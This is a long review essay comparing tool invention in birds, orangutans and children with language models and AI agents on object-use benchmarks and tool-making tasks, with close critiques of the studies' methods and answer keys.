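A better test of invention would use a species that doesn't already bend sticks. Rooks are relatives of crows, and nobody has seen them use tools to get food in the wild. In a study published in 2009, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave four captive rooks a version of Betty's problem. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* (Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues, 2017) reports that three of them succeeded on their first trial and the other on its fourth. Rutz and colleagues considered this the most convincing case so far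 of an animal spontaneously shaping a hook from wire. The University of Cambridge, where Bird did the research, suggested that the rooks' success might reflect general physical intelligence rather than a special adaptation for using tools.

Even the rooks had some advantages. They had already used wooden hooks, so they knew what the tool looked like and only had to work out how to make it from wire. Rooks may also twist and yank twigs when they build nests, so they too could have a habit of bending things.

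Researchers also dispute how the rooks learned. *Insightful problem solving in birds* (Bownds, 2009) describes an exchange of letters in which Lind and colleagues asked whether the rooks had shown insight or "shaping", in which a series of rewards gradually builds up a behaviour. Bird and Emery replied that shaping alone couldn't account for something as new as making a hook. Their reply is reasonable for the first hook, since nobody can reward a bird for something it hasn't yet done. But rewards in earlier tasks could still have taught the rooks some of the steps.

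Goffin's cockatoos, small Indonesian parrots, have neither advantage. They nest in existing tree holes and don't build with twigs. Laumer and colleagues tested 13 captive-reared adults that had made straight stick tools before but had never handled hooks or bendable materials. The birds had up to 15 minutes per trial and could try again on later days. After failing, some birds got a ready-made hook beside the tube, and then a hook already attached to the bucket. The others, the control group, never got a hook.

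No cockatoo solved the task on the first trial. Three eventually bent hooks, two of them after receiving help, and two of the three became reliable. Four birds learned to straighten a bent wire and push food out of a horizontal tube, and two of the four became reliable. Only one bird, Fini, became reliable at both tasks.

Moneypenny, a bird in the control group, made a hook without having seen one. She failed in eight sessions, or about two hours of trying, before her first success, and became reliable only in the sixteenth. In seven of the eight failed sessions she bent the wire into something like a hook, so she may have found the right shape by fiddling. Laumer and colleagues doubt that random fiddling would have been enough, because a bird must bend only the tip, turn the wire round, catch the handle and keep pulling, with no reward until the end. But they accept that she may have started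 bending the wire out of frustration.

In 2017 Laumer and colleagues had no evidence that wild Goffin's cockatoos used tools, despite months of observation. Colbourne and Auersperg report that researchers have since found that some of them make complex sets of tools. This shows how quickly a claim that a species never does something can go out of date, though it doesn't show that wild cockatoos bend hooks.

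The best animal results for spontaneous invention come from orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. Laumer, Call and colleagues (2018), in *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, gave five adults much the same tasks as the cockatoos. Two females, Pini and Padana, bent a straight wire and got the food on their first trial, and kept doing so. Four of the five straightened a bent wire on their first trial, and the fifth did so after using a straight wire.

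Pini first got the bucket out after 1 minute and 44 seconds, and Padana after 5 minutes and 15 seconds. Both would have failed under the one-minute limit that children usually get, although Pini had bent the wire within three seconds of picking it up. Laumer and colleagues then fixed the bucket to the bottom of the tube with Velcro, so that a shallow hook would slip off the handle. Both orangutans responded by making sharper hooks. Pini seems to have learned this by trial and error, since her hooks weren't sharp enough to work well until the eighth trial.

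Prior experience is also a problem here. Ten years earlier, Pini had used a rigid metal hook to pull in a bottle of juice. But Dokana had too, and she never bent a hook, while Padana, who did bend the wire, had only used a wooden rake. Orangutans also bend and weave branches into sleeping nests, so Pini and Padana probably knew a good deal about bending, although they mostly bent the wire with their teeth, which is not how orangutans build nests.

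| Species | Had they used a hook before? | Bent a working hook on the first trial | Bent one eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Caledonian crows (Betty and Abel) | Yes | Betty, by her second trial at the latest | 1 of 2 |
| Rooks | Yes, a wooden one | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Goffin's cockatoos | No, but some used one during the study | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Orangutans | Two had, years earlier | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6, including a six-year-old who joined later |

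These samples are too small to rank the species. If two of five orangutans succeed, the true rate among similar orangutans could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Orangutans also don't represent apes in general. In experiments by Daniel Povinelli, seven young chimpanzees had to straighten one end of a bent wire to get a reward. Only one succeeded, and only after demonstrations and separate training in unbending.

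### Solutions that need no teacher

Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed in 2009 that each species has a "zone of latent solutions", a set of techniques that its members can work out without copying anyone. On this view, a technique could be new to Betty and still be one that many members of her species would find under the right conditions.

Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, explain how this could produce what look like local traditions. Suppose one chimpanzee discovers how to scoop up food with a stick. Others notice it feeding at that spot, or become interested in sticks, and then discover the same technique for themselves. The first animal made their discovery more likely, but they didn't copy its movements. Bandini and Tennie call this reinnovation.

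As evidence, Bandini and Tennie collected cases in which animals developed a technique, apparently without having seen it. In one experiment, two captive chimpanzees in separate groups each came up with a scooping technique that wild chimpanzees use, but no other chimpanzee in either group did. The hypothesis is about what members of a species can discover, so it doesn't predict that most of them will.

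Pandanus tools pose a problem for the hypothesis. In parts of New Caledonia, crows cut tapered tools from barbed pandanus leaves. Colbourne and Auersperg report that even captive adults that are good with sticks don't make pandanus tools when given the leaves if they have never made them before. Young wild crows take a year or more to become proficient and spend much of that time watching their parents. The technique may therefore depend on learning from other crows.

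The latent solutions hypothesis is much easier to confirm than to refute, because a defender could attribute almost any failure to a lack of the right conditions or motivation. That explanation may be true of the captive crows.

Bending a hook is a plausible latent solution for several species. The best evidence comes from Moneypenny, who bent one without ever having seen a hook. But she is only one bird, and proponents of the latent solutions hypothesis look for at least two independent discoveries.

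### Children with a crow's experience

Unlike most of the children, Betty and the rooks had used hooks before they had to make them. In *The effect of prior experience on children's tool innovation*, Whalley, Cutting and Beck (2017) tested how much such experience mattered, in three studies with 299 children aged four to seven.

In the first study, half the children began with a straight pipe cleaner and a hooked one, and used the hook to get a sticker out of the tube. They then tried the same task with only a straight pipe cleaner, much as Betty did when Abel took the hook. The other children started with only the straight pipe cleaner. Every child had a minute for the first attempt.

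Among the four- and five-year-olds, 9 of the 15 who had used a hook then made one, compared with none of the 13 who had not. Among the six- and seven-year-olds, 14 of the 15 who had used a hook made one, compared with 9 of the 15 who had not. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. Like animals that face the same task repeatedly, the children also had two more attempts, but their success rates didn't change significantly.

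Whalley and colleagues next tested whether choosing between two pipe cleaners had helped children by drawing their attention to the hook's shape. Children who were given a hook to use did about as well as those who had to choose it. The third study compared using a hook with only looking at one. When children did this before their first attempt, 17 of 24 younger children succeeded after using a hook, compared with 7 of 23 after only looking. The older children did well either way.

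Most of Betty's advantage over young children therefore seems to come from her earlier experience. Whalley and colleagues conclude that she worked out how to make a hook but already knew that a hook would work. The same is true of the children who used a hook first. Under the strict definition of innovation, which requires the solver to imagine the tool, neither Betty nor these children innovated.

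The rooks did somewhat better in this comparison. After using wooden hooks, they made hooks out of wire, whereas children who have made a pipe-cleaner hook don't go on to build one from dowels. Whalley and colleagues find this remarkable. But the two problems are not quite the same, because the children had to join rods together, while the rooks could bend the wire over the rim of the tube.

### How much of the ranking survives?

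A fair comparison does not show that crows are better inventors than young children. Betty was one of only two crows tested, and she had already used hooks. Among children with similar experience, most four- and five-year-olds and nearly all six- and seven-year-olds succeeded within a minute. All four rooks succeeded, but four birds are too few to show that rooks do better than a group in which 14 of 15 children succeeded.

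The cockatoos had no experience with hooks, and on their first trial they did as badly as the youngest children who also had none, even though the cockatoos had 15 minutes and the children had one. Moneypenny later succeeded, but nobody has tested whether a four-year-old would too if given two hours and sixteen sessions.

Orangutans have the strongest claim to have outdone young children. Padana, an adult orangutan, invented a hook on her first trial without having used one before, which few four- or five-year-olds do. But most adult humans find the task easy, and the six-year-old orangutan, Tanah, succeeded in only 6 of 20 trials, usually after many minutes. Comparing adult apes with preschool children doesn't separate the effects of species and age.

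The evidence still supports the more modest claim that bending a hook is not a uniquely human ability. A single animal can establish this. If Betty repeatedly bends wire into hooks, at least one crow can do it. Similarly, Moneypenny shows that a cockatoo can make a hook without first seeing one.

We can't tell from one animal how common the ability is, and we can rarely tell how it works, especially if nobody knows the animal's full history. Researchers and journalists paid attention to Betty because she made a hook, and they would have had little reason to write about Abel. Comparing her with the average child therefore also means comparing a top performer from one group with a typical member of another.

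It would be fairer to compare Betty with the children who succeed without help. In the third study by Whalley and colleagues, 4 of 47 four- and five-year-olds made a hook before anyone had shown them one or let them use one. These children did more than Betty, because they had to think of the hook as well as make it. But their success doesn't show that four-year-olds in general can invent hooks.

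An animal that solves one tool problem well may not do well on the next. A cockatoo named Figaro became known in 2012 for inventing stick tools. In the 2017 study, he used a ready-made hook correctly almost from the start but made one in only 6 of 21 trials. But Pini and Padana were also among the best of the Leipzig orangutans at other tool tasks, so some differences between individuals may be fairly general across tasks.

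Whalley and colleagues suggest testing crows and their relatives on the hook task before the birds have used a hook. With enough birds and the control task that Rutz and colleagues wanted, researchers could find out how often crows think of a hook for themselves and how often they bend wire regardless.

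## Can language models find new uses for familiar objects?

A language model can't bend a wire, so researchers usually test its inventiveness with verbal problems. They describe a goal, say that the usual tool is missing, and ask what else would do the job. These problems test the kind of tool innovation in which a familiar object gets a new use.

By 2024, the best models did about as well as adults on problems like this, at least when they could choose from a short list of objects. Scores were much lower on more detailed tests from 2026, but people did just as badly on one of them. Nearly all of these tests name the available objects, so they are more like choosing a hook than thinking of one.

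### Drawing a circle without a compass

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, gave children, adults and language models a set of these problems. In one, the goal is to draw a circle without a compass, and the options are a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The teapot works because a person can trace its round base, even though teapots have nothing to do with geometry. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler is little help in drawing a circle, and the stove is irrelevant.

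Yiu and colleagues count choosing the teapot as innovation. In what they call an imitation task, they also asked which of the same objects goes best with a compass. The right answer is the ruler. They expected models to do well at imitation, because models learn from text in which related things often appear together, and to have more trouble with innovation.

The 42 children, aged three to seven, saw the problems as animations. The 30 adults and the models got the same problems, but the models got them only as text. Because a model's answer can depend on the order of the options, Yiu and colleagues asked each model every question six times, once for each possible order.

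| | Imitation (ruler) | Innovation (teapot) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children aged three to seven | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Random guessing would score 33%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 9%, which is so far below chance that something must have drawn it to the wrong answers, presumably the association between rulers and compasses.

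These models are all long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for machines to innovate with tools as a small child does. They took this to support their view that language models are a cultural technology, like print or libraries, which passes on what people already know.

The evidence for a gap between children and the best model was weak even then. GPT-4 scored nine points lower than the children, but given the margins of error Yiu and colleagues report, that difference could be due to chance. The children also trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children, as Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Affordances*, and nobody concluded from this that children can't innovate.

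The gap between the best model and children was also closing quickly. A May 2023 draft of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), did not include GPT-4 and described the models as "much less capable" than children. The final version appeared in October with GPT-4 added, and the gap was about two-thirds smaller.

### Recognising a tool and thinking of one

In the draft, Yiu and colleagues explain that they tested whether children could select a substitute from a list of objects because building a tool from scratch is hard for young children. They cite the 2011 hook experiments, in which young children usually chose the right pipe cleaner but rarely thought of making a hook. A test that offers a choice is therefore likely to make children look good.

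The teapot problem is harder than choosing a hook in some ways. A hook is the right shape for catching a handle, but teapots aren't designed for drawing, and the ruler is a tempting wrong answer. A child who picks the teapot has shown some flexibility, but she only had to notice that one of three objects is round, not think of a teapot herself. She also doesn't have to say how she would use it, so she could choose it because circles are round, without thinking of tracing the base.

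The study shows that in 2023 young children were better than most language models, and perhaps slightly better than the best one, at recognising an unusual object that would work. It doesn't show that children innovate and models do not, at least if innovating means coming up with the tool. If the researchers had asked "What could you use to draw a circle?" and offered no options, the children might have done much worse. The models might have done worse too, or they might have done better because there would have been no ruler to mislead them.

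### Twenty new problems

A published test can end up in models' training data. Yiu and colleagues encountered this in a separate experiment, in which models had to work out which blocks switch on a machine. Some models cited the team's earlier papers as the source of their answers.

To avoid this, Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems. They also made the choice harder by adding a second tempting wrong answer, so guessing would score 25%. In one problem, the task is to drive in a nail without a hammer. The screwdriver and the saw are wrong, and the right answer is a saucepan, because it is heavy, hard and flat.

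In the first experiment, 100 people in Britain scored about 86%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, scored about 74% when it had to reply with only an object's name. With step-by-step prompting, which told it to assess each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%, almost the same as the people.

At least part of the 12-point deficit therefore reflected performance rather than competence, because GPT-4o could solve more of the problems than its one-word answers suggested. Yiu and colleagues did not try step-by-step prompting, so their scores may understate what GPT-4 could do.

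The longer answers also suggest where older models went wrong. In one problem, the right answer for carrying water without a glass was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose it only 10% of the time. It wrote that a swimming cap "is designed to keep water out rather than hold it in", although a material that keeps water out can also hold it in. GPT-4o chose the cap every time and suggested turning it upside down. For sweeping the floor, GPT-4o always chose a wig, while GPT-3.5 never did, on the grounds that a wig is a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool.

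GPT-3.5's answers look like functional fixedness. Gjerde and colleagues found that the older models usually identified the properties the job required but often failed to find them in an unlikely object. They suggest that the newer models are better at breaking objects down into properties and recombining them. That is plausible, but a model's written explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Gjerde and colleagues also accept that behavioural studies alone can't show how the models do it.

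### More options, and pictures

The second experiment had 296 participants and added two models from Anthropic. Some participants got the original problems, some got nine options instead of four, and others saw pictures of the four objects instead of their names.

| | Four options | Four options, step by step | Nine options | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 86% | 71% | 83% |
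| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 81% | 65% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 55% | 32% | |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 52% | 35% | |

Step-by-step prompting helped less this time, by about five points on average, probably because the ordinary prompt now let models explain their answers, so they already did some reasoning without being told to. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's score on the original problems was again too close to the human score to distinguish the two.

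With five extra options, people's scores fell by nine points and most of the models' scores fell by ten or eleven. Gjerde and colleagues had expected a large drop only for the older models. The newer models still did far better than the 11% that guessing would give, so a short list of options can't explain most of their success. But the longer list makes it easier to see how much any list helps, since a person at home without a hammer has to consider hundreds of objects rather than nine.

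Pictures made little difference to the scores of people or GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 28 points. The reasoning required was the same, so the model presumably had trouble getting the relevant facts from a picture. A tester who used only pictures would have badly underestimated how well this model could reason about objects.

### The cucumber

Both GPT models did very badly on one problem that 80% of people solved. The goal was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife, and the options included a ruler, a vegetable peeler and a whisk. The right answer is the ruler, because it has a thin, hard edge and cucumbers are soft. Both models rejected the ruler as not sharp enough and usually chose the peeler, even though they described the peeler as not ideal.

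Gjerde and colleagues suggest that people may need to have handled rulers and soft food to know that a ruler will go through it. The cucumber problem fits this idea, but one problem in 20 is weak evidence. GPT-4o did well on the problems about carrying water, sweeping and hammering, which are just as physical. The peeler is also easier to defend than most of the wrong answers, since it has a blade and people use it on vegetables. Still, four in five people agreed on the ruler, so the models missed something that most people know.

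The results show that models trained on text and images can recognise new uses for familiar objects, but not that they can invent such uses unprompted. Gjerde and colleagues also concede that, although their 20 problems are new, the models' training text probably contains many examples of household objects being put to unusual uses.

### Writing a plan instead of choosing

MacGyver, a collection of problems that Yufei Tian and colleagues published in 2024, comes closer to testing invention. Each problem describes a predicament and the objects at hand, and the model has to write a plan. In one, a person needs to remove debris from the bottom of a deep swimming pool without a long net. They have a short skimmer, a pool noodle broken in half, leaky goggles and long tongs. The model is still given a list of objects, but it has to work out how to use them and may need to combine several.

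*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed instructions help on 100 of these problems. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted each problem twice. In one attempt it only had to propose a solution. In the other it had to list the objects, divide them into parts, work out what each part could do, and check the plan against the constraints. GPT-5.2, a newer and stronger model, graded the plans from 1 to 5.

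The checklist made little difference. It raised the average grade for feasibility from 3.44 to 3.52 and the grade for using objects' physical properties correctly from 3.44 to 3.54, but made the plans slightly less creative. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), the same team repeated the comparison with pictures of the scenes, and the checklist made the plans slightly more creative. We can't conclude much from changes this small, which can reverse when the format changes.

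Open-ended plans are also hard to grade. A grader has to judge whether each plan would work and how inventive it is, and when there are thousands of plans, the grader is usually another language model. This was one reason Qian and colleagues built a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in which each problem has a single correct answer.

### The right object but the wrong part

CreativityBench, which appeared in May 2026, contains about 14,000 problems set in ordinary rooms, a garage and a garden. Qian and colleagues created it by starting with the answers and working back to the questions, using GPT-5.2 for nearly every step.

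GPT-5.2 divided common household objects into parts and described each part, including its shape, material and stiffness, and whether it was wet or hard to reach. It then listed six uses for each part, one ordinary and five improvised. The improvised uses ranged from desperate (level 1) to easy and natural (level 5). For example, a glass lens in a pair of spectacles ordinarily focuses light, but a person could also break it and cut tape with the pieces. This is a level 2 use because it is dangerous and ruins the spectacles.

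A program made each problem by picking one of these uses as the answer. GPT-5.2 then wrote a short story about someone who needed that use, without naming the object or the part, and compared the answer with the other parts of the same object and with the parts of other objects. If another part of the same object was better or nearly as good, the program picked a new answer. If another object had a part that good, the program left that object out. Each problem kept 3 to 12 worse objects as wrong options.

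The model taking the test reads the story and the full description of every object. It has to name one object and one of its parts, and explain how to use that part. The main score is the percentage of problems in which both the object and the part match the answer key. Objects have about seven parts on average, so guessing would succeed 2 or 3% of the time.

The ten models that Qian and colleagues tested chose the right object in 51% of problems on average, but chose both the right object and the right part in only 19%.

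| | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57% | 12% |
| Average of ten models | 51% | 19% |
| People (100 problems) | 45% | 15% |

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, going from 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) added six points, and going from 14 to 32 billion added one. GPT-5.2 scored barely higher than GPT-5 Mini.

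Qian and colleagues were also struck that GPT-5.2, a strong reasoner, scored lower than three much smaller Qwen models, though it trailed one of them by less than a point. They conclude that reasoning well and discovering new uses are separate abilities. However, when the Qwen models found the right part, they explained its use badly, so it isn't clear that they had discovered a new use. A grading model gave Qwen3-32B's explanations 2.6 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.9 for GPT-5.2's.

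### Rare uses, and models that stop looking

Models did better when the correct use was common, whether Qian and colleagues measured this by the number of similar uses in their database or by how natural the use was. One explanation is that the models rely on uses they already know, and their training text mentions common improvisations more often than rare ones. Another is that the rarest uses are poor ideas. A person would resort to a level 1 use, such as one that requires breaking someone's glasses, only if nothing else were available, so a model might reasonably avoid suggesting it.

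Roughly a sixth of the problems don't test improvisation. One of the six levels of use is the part's ordinary use, and Qian and colleagues say they balanced the levels about evenly.

Prompting made little difference here too. On a sample of 1,400 problems, a step-by-step procedure changed GPT-5.2's score from 14.2% to 14.0%, while two other models gained about four points. Making the output more random didn't reliably help either, though it might be expected to produce more original ideas. With more randomness, smaller models often named objects or parts that didn't exist.

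Making the models request each object's description separately had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14% to 8%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 25% to 7%. Most models looked at only a few objects before answering. When GPT-5.2 got both the object and the part wrong, it had looked at the correct object only 8% of the time. In these cases it usually settled on another object without examining the correct one, rather than examining it and missing its use.

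### Are the answers right?

GPT-5.2 scored only 18% on a test whose answers it had produced. This could be because it is easier to make up a problem for a known answer than to solve one, as with riddles, and GPT-5.2 had no memory of having written the problems. But the low score could equally mean that the answer key is unreliable, and there are several reasons to think it partly is.

The best evidence comes from a test of people, in which Qian and colleagues gave 100 of the problems to ten participants with a background in science or technology. The participants chose the right object 45% of the time and both the right object and the right part 15% of the time, slightly below the average model. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the effort of reading about dozens of parts without seeing them, and say the task is more like inspecting symbols than everyday improvisation.

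They are probably right about the effort. But the paper presents creative tool use as something that people do routinely and models do badly. People also do badly on this test, so GPT-5.2's score of 18% can't show that it lacks an ability that people have.

After answering, the same people saw the official answers and the reasons for them, and rated how persuasive they were, giving an average of 3.6 out of 5. That is respectable for improvised solutions, but lower than one would expect if each problem had one clearly best answer.

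The checks on the answer key were also less independent than they sound. When GPT-5.2 compared a proposed answer with an alternative, its instructions labelled the proposed answer "gold", revealing which one was meant to be better. People later reviewed only 0.1% of the output, which would be about 14 of the 14,280 finished problems.

Qian and colleagues also report that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the official answer better than the models' wrong answers more than 95% of the time. But Gemini had first been given the reasons for preferring the official answer. Even the lowest mark it could give described the model's answer as "somewhat reasonable".

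Gemini also graded how feasible each proposed action was, regardless of the official answer. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.4 out of 5 when it chose the right object and part, and 4.3 when it got both wrong, which suggests that many of its wrong answers would have worked.

The same grades show that other models made more serious mistakes. Qwen3-32B's average fell from 3.2 to 2.7 when it chose the wrong object. Qian and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. The most common was that the object's shape, material or mechanics didn't suit the job. This is weaker evidence than the feasibility grades, because the sorting relied on the stated reasons for preferring the official answer.

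Qian and colleagues say they use a single answer per problem to make measurement clear, and that they don't deny a problem can have several solutions. That is a fair reason to compare models on the same answer key, but not to treat 100% as achievable. If a typical problem has several reasonable answers, even a perfect problem-solver would often miss the official one, and scores would level off well below 100% as models improved. This may partly explain the small gains from larger models.

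The 18% is therefore better understood as how often GPT-5.2 agrees with a debatable answer key. The model can probably find a workable tool a good deal more often, but the test doesn't measure that.

### Searching a pictured room

The same team's work with pictures, also from May 2026, makes searching part of the test. The model is given a computer-generated picture of a room and a problem to solve. Before answering, it can request a closer picture of any object, and then of any part of that object. Qian and colleagues kept 333 problems for testing after filtering for quality.

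GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in either paper, found the right object and part in 19% of the problems. The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 24%. Stronger models have come out since May, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do by the end of 2026. The pictured problems also use the database that GPT-5.2 wrote for CreativityBench, including its doubtful answers.

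GPT-5.4 also stopped searching early, looking closely at fewer than two objects per problem on average. But more searching wasn't enough, since Qwen3-VL-8B looked at about five objects and got the same score.

Some findings from the text version did not carry over. Models were no better at common uses than at rare ones. Their scores usually fell when the room contained other objects with similar uses. In the text version, similar objects had helped, perhaps by hinting at the kind of use required. Qian and colleagues suggest that a more natural use is harder to pick out in a picture because more objects seem suited to it. They may be right, but because the two versions disagree, neither can establish a general rule about rare uses.

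Training had a much larger effect than model size. Qian and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on examples of a systematic search, then on pairs of responses to teach them to prefer reasoning based on what the pictures showed over reasoning that merely sounded plausible. The smaller model's score rose from 16% to 42% and the larger one's from 19% to 39%. The smaller model also needed only a third as many steps. None of the rooms, objects or parts in the training problems appeared in the test.

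Training on only 868 problems more than doubled the models' low scores, which suggests that those scores were not due to a fixed limit on what models of this kind can do. The models may have become better at finding tools, or they may have learned which sort of answer the database tends to favour.

Qian and colleagues' examples suggest some of both. In one problem, the user needs to trim wrapping paper without a ruler. Before training, the larger model fixed on the rubber grip of a pen, which is useless as a straight edge, and the smaller one kept inspecting the grip and other unsuitable parts until it ran out of turns. After training, the larger model chose the stiff lid of a storage bin, which is a real improvement.

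In another problem, a metal towel hook is pressing into a painted wall, and the user wants something small to protect the paint. The official answer is the rubber pad on the end of a shower-curtain rod. Before training, the larger model chose a towel, which was marked wrong. After training, it chose the rubber pad. Qian and colleagues argue that a towel could bunch up or slip, but many people would rather fold a towel than take the pad off their shower rod.

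## Can AI agents invent tools and methods while they work?

A program that does a particular job on request is a tool, so an agent that can write and run code can make tools as it works. This is closer to the hook task than choosing objects from a list is. By 2026, agents could make useful tools when asked, but in an experiment that let them decide whether to make one, larger models were often less likely to do so than smaller models. Agents have improved fastest at discovering the rules of unfamiliar games. In March 2026, the best models scored under 1% on a test of this, and by September one had scored 99.9%.

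### How an agent makes a software tool

Suppose a company asks an agent to total several hundred invoices with different layouts. The agent could read every invoice and copy out the amount, or it could write a short function that takes an invoice and returns the amount.

The model writes the function's code and gives it a name, a description and a list of inputs. The scaffold runs the code on a few invoices and passes the results back to the model, along with any error messages. If the function crashes or returns the wrong amount, the model edits the code and the scaffold runs it again. Once the function works, the scaffold saves it in a library, which can be as simple as a folder of files. When a similar job comes up, the scaffold searches the descriptions and shows the model any that match. The model can then call the function as it would one written by a developer.

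The library is necessary because the model's parameters don't change while it works. If the scaffold doesn't save the function, the agent has to write it again next time.

Two systems from 2023 did much to establish this approach. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Tianle Cai and colleagues had a powerful model write reusable tools for a weaker one to use. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that this improved performance on BIG-Bench, a large set of test problems. The other system, Voyager, played Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. According to *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026), Voyager used GPT-4 to propose objectives and write code to achieve them, and it stored the scripts that worked.

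Neither system is strong evidence of invention. Cai and colleagues told their model to make tools, so the idea of making them didn't come from the model. Voyager had more freedom, but it used GPT-4, which had learned a good deal about Minecraft from its training text. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues give the example of rotten flesh, which players usually get by killing zombies. A new player would have to find this out, but GPT-4 already had the information.

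Later systems added better ways to search the library and check its tools. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* trains a model to make and use tools at the same time. Its method tests each new tool on up to 16 held-out questions, which helps catch tools that work only on the model's current example.

### Tools made to order

If an agent makes a tool and then fails at its task, the tool may be bad or the agent may have misused a good one. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by having one model make the tools and another use them.

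Xia and colleagues started with 86 published sets of software tools for jobs such as managing files and analysing data. The model being tested got a plain description of what was needed, but no list of functions or inputs, so it had to decide which functions to provide and then write them. A second model, always Qwen3-14B, then tried to complete a series of tasks with the new tools. The score compared its success with the new tools to its success with the original ones, so a score of 1 would mean the new tools were just as useful.

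Each model made its tools in a single pass and, separately, as an agent with up to ten steps to run its code and fix mistakes.

| Model making the tools | Single pass | With testing and repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.372 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.330 | 0.433 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.215 | 0.585 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.103 | 0.581 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.012 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.181 |

All 14 models did better when they could test and repair their work. Many early failures were basic. Only 14% of the tool sets that Gemini 3 Flash wrote in a single pass would run, compared with 98% after repair. Its low first score is therefore weak evidence about whether it knew what tools to make. Pini, the orangutan whose first hooks were too shallow to work well, also needed practice to carry out a good idea.

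Even the repaired tools were unreliable. Only about a quarter of GPT-5.1's tools passed a strict set of checks that included unusual and invalid inputs. Some figures in the paper's text also don't match its main results table, so small differences between models mean little.

This test requires more than calling a supplied function, because the model has to work out what the tools should be. But it is told that tools are needed and roughly what they should do. This is a bit like asking a child who hasn't seen a hook to make something that can catch a handle. She doesn't have to realize that she needs such a tool, which is the step most young children miss. The original tools also came from public websites, so some of them, or very similar ones, may have been in the models' training data.

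### Tools nobody asked for

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues invented a text game to test whether an agent would decide for itself to make a tool when it could also manage without one. They called the game Lomekwi, after the site of the earliest documented tool use. The agent is in a vault and must open nine to eleven locked doors within a limited number of actions. Each time it searches a door, it finds a shard and a key to a randomly chosen door.

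The agent can keep searching until it has every key. Or it can combine the right two types of shard into a machine, which produces the key to any door the agent uses it on. The instructions list "combine" as a possible action but don't mention a machine. Each object's name is a single letter, so a model can't guess from the name what the object is for.

With ten doors, opening them all by searching takes about 39 actions on average, and the agent is allowed 47. Judging by the rules, using the machine should take roughly 24 to 30, so an agent that knew about the machine would have good reason to build it.

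Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues divide the agent's success into parts:

S = C × R × E + G

S is the probability that the agent opens every door. C, or curiosity, is the probability that it holds the right shards at some point. R, or recognition, is the probability that it then builds the machine, and E, or efficiency, is the probability that it wins once it has built the machine. G is the probability that it wins without the machine.

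Suppose an agent gets the right shards in 90% of games, builds the machine in half of those, and wins with it 80% of the time. It then wins 36% of all games with the machine. If it also wins 30% of all games by searching, S is 66%. Another agent could reach 66% without ever building anything, and S alone would not distinguish the two.

Ten Claude and Qwen models played 180 games each. In general, larger models won more often and were better at collecting the shards and using the machine. But they were often less likely to build it. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5 27B built it less often than the 4B version.

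Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues interpret this as a decline in the ability to discover tools. I think a simpler explanation is that the larger models had less reason to take risks.

The instructions were to use as few actions as possible, and every failed combination uses one up. A model that is good at searching may reasonably avoid combinations that might do nothing.

Their second experiment supports this explanation. Qwen models had to do a long division and could also call between 4 and 20 tools, whose names and descriptions gave no hint of what the tools did. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues calculated that if exactly one tool gave the answer, the smallest Qwen3.5 model would have found it 29% of the time and the largest 2%. But the largest rarely needed a tool, because it solved 157 of its 180 problems by hand, compared with 35 for the smallest.

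The researchers then told the models that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which. The largest Qwen3.5 model's rate of finding it rose from 2% to 60%. The model could already search through the tools, so its earlier score reflected performance rather than competence. Qwen3 32B had more reason to look for a tool, because it solved none of the problems by hand, yet it found the right one only 6% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it.

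A similar hint, that they could "make something" with the puppet Heinz's materials, had no clear effect on how many children made a hook. But a child told she could make something still has to imagine the hook, while a model told that one of the tools works only has to try them in turn. The division task measures whether models will try unlabelled tools, which is only a small part of invention. The Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models also had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and might have behaved differently with it on.

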